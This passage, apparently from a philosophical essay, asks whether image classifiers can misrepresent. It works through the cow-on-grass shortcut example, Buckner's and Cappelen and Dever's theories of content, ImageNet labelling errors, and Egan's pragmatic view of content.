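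Buckner also describes an experiment he ran with Bugnyar and Reber on ravens, which hide food differently when another raven is watching. Sceptics had suggested that ravens represent only the direction of another bird's gaze, not what it can see. The researchers taught ravens to find hidden food by looking through a peephole. Later, when the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played raven sounds, the birds hid food as if another raven were watching, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represented seeing all along, though he notes that some sceptics disagree.

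### A classifier that others correct

Like the frog, a classifier with fixed weights does not change in response to its errors. After processing 10,000 pictures of camels on grass, it would still give the same picture the same label as at the start. Its weights did change in response to errors during training, but the corrections came from the labels. Buckner excludes this kind of training because a programmer or "oracle" who already has the concept of a cow identifies the errors, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

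The boundary is less clear than this suggests. In one of Buckner's own examples, the psychologist William James learned to tell claret from Burgundy by trying to predict the labels. Those labels, like a classifier's, came from people who already knew the answer. But James noticed his own mistakes, whereas a separate program compares a classifier's output with the label and adjusts the weights. If we count that program as part of the learner, the learner does detect errors, but only errors about labels, so it would come to track what people call a cow, which is slightly different from tracking cows.

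It is also unclear whether more training would change the inner unit that fires on grass. Suppose training resumes with pictures in which cows and camels stand on grass equally often, and horns are visible on 60% of the cows but none of the camels. Let the unit's activation be

a = u · g + v · h

where g and h are 1 when the picture contains grass or horns and 0 otherwise, and u and v are the strengths of the unit's responses to them. If w is the unit's weight in the score for "cow", and half the pictures show cows, the simplest loss increases v in proportion to 0.30 · w and leaves u unchanged. The unit would start to respond to horns as well as grass. The usual losses would also weaken its response to grass, so it might be on its way to tracking cows.

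But if another unit already detects horns, the network could rely more on that unit while the grass unit goes on detecting grass. Something similar happened when Kirichenko and colleagues improved how networks classify birds by retraining only the last layer. Researchers could test which outcome is more likely by resuming training several times and checking what the grass unit detects each time.

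On Buckner's definition, even a frozen unit might mean "cow" if training *would* improve its response to cows, because the definition includes the words "if it is revised at all". But in a note he denies ambitious content to agents that can't improve even when they receive strong evidence of error. A classifier without its training program seems to be in that position, although an engineer could restore the program.

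Buckner's theory covers just one kind of content, so it doesn't limit the classifier to feature content. Because he also allows simpler kinds that come from evolution or basic learning, a theory based on training could still give the output unit the content "cow".

Buckner also assigns forward-looking content to whole agents, and a classifier is a poor candidate for one. An animal can walk around an object, listen to it and remember similar ones, but a classifier receives one picture and returns a list of scores. A company that collects its classifier's mistakes, pays people to correct the labels and retrains it every month comes closer to being such an agent. It can find and reduce the classifier's errors, but only because it includes people who can recognise the objects.

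### Errors as failed predictions

A related view, raised in replies to johnswentworth and Petersen's dialogue, is that a state is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone sees a dim shape in a field and their "horse" state becomes active. If they confidently expected a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, they were wrong. But if they expected either animal with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may describe their state accurately. On this view, an agent can be wrong even if it can't learn from the mistake, so fixed weights don't prevent a classifier from being wrong.

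A bare classifier predicts very little beyond a label. If it gives "cow" a probability of 95% whenever there is grass, as the training pictures would justify, one camel on grass doesn't refute it. That probability implies about 25 camels among 500 new pictures with grass. If there are 250, the probability is badly wrong, but the count doesn't show whether the fault lies in the grass unit or in the weight that connects it to "cow".

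A network that predicts further views of a scene can be wrong in more ways than a classifier can. Suppose a network learns from video by predicting the next frame, and an animal's head is hidden behind a hedge. A state that means "cow" should lead the network to predict horns or a cow's muzzle. A state that means "grass" should lead it to predict more grass around the animal's feet. If a camel's head appears, the first prediction fails, but the second may still succeed. In the network that only sorts cows from camels, both states would simply raise the score for "cow".

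Learning from video could therefore give researchers better evidence about which content a state has. Some ambiguity would remain, because a convincing replica of a cow might match all the network's predictions about what the camera will record. A system that also kept learning while it explored would come closer to meeting Buckner's requirements.

### Meaning from the training labels

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that a network's content depends largely on its history and surroundings, a view that philosophers call externalism. On their view, researchers who look only inside a network are looking for its content in the wrong place. Similarly, examining the atoms in a banknote won't reveal why it is worth money, because its value depends on how people use it.

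Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone first gives a person a name, and other speakers pass it on, each intending to use it for the same person. A speaker at the end of this chain can refer to Napoleon while having false beliefs about him. A neural network doesn't take part in the naming and has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for something in its training that plays a similar role.

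Cappelen and Dever use the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates borrowers. People marked past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the program to match those marks. Cappelen and Dever propose that this anchors the output "high risk" to the property of being high risk. By the same reasoning, a classifier's output "cow" means "cow" because people gave pictures of cows that label. If the classifier outputs "cow" for a camel on grass, the output is false, however the network arrived at it.

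This supports the category reading of the output but doesn't extend easily to the grass unit, because people labelled pictures and nobody assigned a meaning to that unit. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that much more work is needed on internal states that never appear as output.

Even the choice of loss function might affect what the output means. Suppose a borrower is high risk, and SmartCredit lowers its probability for "high risk" from 0.01 to 0.001. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, which squares the errors in the probabilities, but by 50% under a logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, and could make the output represent a slightly different property.

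When several accounts of content are possible, Cappelen and Dever favour the one that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This could count against the category reading. If half the animals on grass are camels, a person who reads the output "cow" as "there is grass" will learn something true more often than one who reads it as "there is a cow". It seems odd that an output would stop being mistaken just because a network has become unreliable. Cappelen and Dever accept, however, that the best interpretation may depend on where and how people use a system.

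Cappelen and Dever also discuss a cancer detector that keeps learning after its original training. It might correct its teachers' mistakes, start detecting a more useful medical category or drift towards something of no interest. On Buckner's theory, how the detector is likely to develop could determine what it represents now, provided it corrected its own errors. Cappelen and Dever think that what it represents may not be fixed until people develop stable practices for interpreting such systems.

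### What the annotators fixed

If people supply the standard, an output's content depends on what they did when they applied the label. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer who mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as "high risk". The output means "high risk or one of A, B and C" if its content depends on what all the marked cases share, but just "high risk" if its content depends on what the programmer intended.

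ImageNet has this problem on a large scale. According to *Are we done with ImageNet? (2020)*, ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each category and then asked people whether the category was present. Someone who confirms that a picture contains a desk hasn't said that "desk" is the best label for it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification (2020)* found that, when annotators answered this kind of question about several labels, they chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures.

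Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined the pictures researchers use to test networks on ImageNet. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts the share of pictures with no correct label at about 5%, based on 625 of the 1,000 categories.

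Earlier estimates of the share of incorrect labels range from 6%, cited in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement (2024)*, to about 20%, cited in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset (2024)*. These figures describe test pictures, so they don't directly measure the labels used to train the networks. *Flaws of ImageNet* also mentions a check of the training set in which about 90% of the labels matched a model's predictions. But no person reviewed those pictures, and a model's prediction can match a wrong label.

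If wrong labels are even roughly as common in training, no ordinary category covers every picture with a given label. We could look for the property that fits the labels best, but that might be a shortcut. Suppose that 12% of the pictures labelled "cow" contain no cow, while 95% contain grass. Suppose there are equally many pictures labelled "camel", of which none contains a cow and 5% contain grass. "Cow" then matches the labels for 94% of all the pictures and "grass" for 95%, even though the annotators meant "cow".

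Fixing content by the annotators' intentions can give odd results too. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions* describes a review, done with ecologists, of 13,450 test pictures in 269 categories, mostly of wild animals. In some categories, more than 90% of the labels were wrong. If a training set had the same fault, a network might learn to give the name of one species to pictures of another. It would then nearly always be wrong by the annotators' intentions, but usually right by what its training pictures showed. Both standards give the output an animal as its content, so we can't decide between them from the category reading alone.

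Annotators may not have had a definite intention. *Are we done with ImageNet?* notes that some categories separate essentially identical groups of pictures, and Volkov and colleagues found that problems with definitions emerged only during labelling. If two labels cover the same objects, nothing in the picture can make one label right and the other wrong.

Wrong labels also affect the evidence for misrepresentation. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that are difficult for networks, are wrong. When a network's output differs from one of these labels, someone needs to look at the picture before counting the output as an error.

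### Content as a useful description

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, doubts that there is always a fact about which content is correct. She criticizes Shea's preference for direct correlations, which leads him to say that the frog's state represents nutritious flying objects. Egan replies that the state's correlations with flies and with small, dark, moving things are just as real, and that the frog exploits all three. She argues that nutritious objects give the simplest explanation only because the theorist has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients.

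The same criticism applies to the grass unit. If the task is to find cows, the content "cow" most directly explains why the unit is useful, but if the task is to predict annotators' labels, "picture that people label 'cow'" explains this more directly.

Egan regards content as a gloss, a convenient summary of how a state correlates with the world. A scientist could describe what activates the grass unit and how the unit affects the label without saying that it represents anything. The unit's response to a camel on grass counts as a mistake if we call it a cow detector, but not if we call it a grass detector. On her view, the two descriptions can suit different purposes and still be consistent with the same account of how the network works. Neither is arbitrary, because each fits some of the relevant correlations and "penguin" would fit none.

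Egan holds that the contents scientists really need are the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function a system computes. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that adversarial examples are a counterexample to this view. Researchers know the function an image classifier computes, yet adversarial examples surprised them. The same altered picture can also fool networks with different weights, so Facchin thinks the numbers inside the networks can't explain the shared error. He points out that Ilyas and colleagues, and Zhou and Firestone, explain adversarial examples in terms of features or how objects look.

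This objection is weaker than it seems. Knowing a function's formula doesn't mean knowing all its consequences, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't mean knowing the best move. We can also mention a pattern in photographs when explaining something without claiming that a state represents it, and Egan allows explanations to include correlations with the world. Training on the robustified pictures that Ilyas and colleagues made gave a network some resistance to adversarial examples, which counts against Facchin's further claim that changing the training pictures doesn't seem to change how networks respond to such examples.

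### Whether the mistake is ours

Someone could object that if people supply the standard, the mistake is theirs. On this view, the network only did what its training made it do, and the person who reads "cow" as a report about an animal forms the false belief.

A map can also be wrong by a standard borrowed from people. People decide which symbol means "bridge", but if the symbol is in the wrong place, the map is wrong, even though it takes a cartographer to correct it. A thermometer that shows 15 degrees in a room at 20 degrees is wrong for the same reason. The output "cow" for a picture of a camel can therefore be a real error, although the classifier doesn't treat it as one.

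This reply works less well for inner units, because they have no equivalent of a map key that fixes what they stand for. Suppose a researcher names a unit "cow" after seeing that pictures of cows activate it, then finds that camels on grass activate it too. The researcher may have misread the unit, as a hiker misreads a map by mistaking a contour line for a footpath. To conclude instead that the unit misrepresents camels as cows, the researcher needs a reason besides the name to think it represents cows, such as how training shaped the unit or how it would change with more experience.

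Another response is to stop attributing content to the output and treat it as evidence, as people treat smoke as evidence of fire. Cappelen and Dever consider this for a stop sign detector. They point out that we could no longer call its response to an adversarial example a misclassification, because the altered picture would only show which property the detector had been tracking. We would also need a reason to expect that property to accompany stop signs in new pictures. They suspect that a full account of what makes the output reliable evidence would come close to a theory of content.

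For some purposes, it matters little whether the standard for error comes from people or from the network itself. A hospital whose network misses collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains has to fix the problem whether or not the network could have detected its own error. The source of the standard matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a system that detects an error may correct it.

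### What a claim of misrepresentation should state

A claim that a network misrepresents something should identify the vehicle, the proposed content, the standard that gives it that content, and the evidence. Without the standard, it is easy to confuse a disagreement about meaning with one about what the network does. These examples show what such claims could look like.

| Vehicle | Proposed content | Standard | Evidence needed |
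|---|---|---|---|
| Output score for "hummingbird" | "Hummingbird" | The meaning of the label that people applied | The score is highest for a picture of bees on a feeder with no hummingbird |
| Inner unit that fires on grass | "Cow" | What made the unit useful in training | Records show that it gained influence by helping to identify cows, and it fires when no cow is present |
| The same inner unit | "Grass" | What the unit came to respond to in training | Tests separate grass from similar patterns, and it fires for a green carpet |

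A photograph and the ordinary meaning of the label are enough to judge whether the hummingbird score misrepresents the object. Claims that the inner unit misrepresents something also need evidence from inside the network and a defence of the chosen standard. The fact that the unit fired for a camel on grass does not by itself show a misrepresentation.
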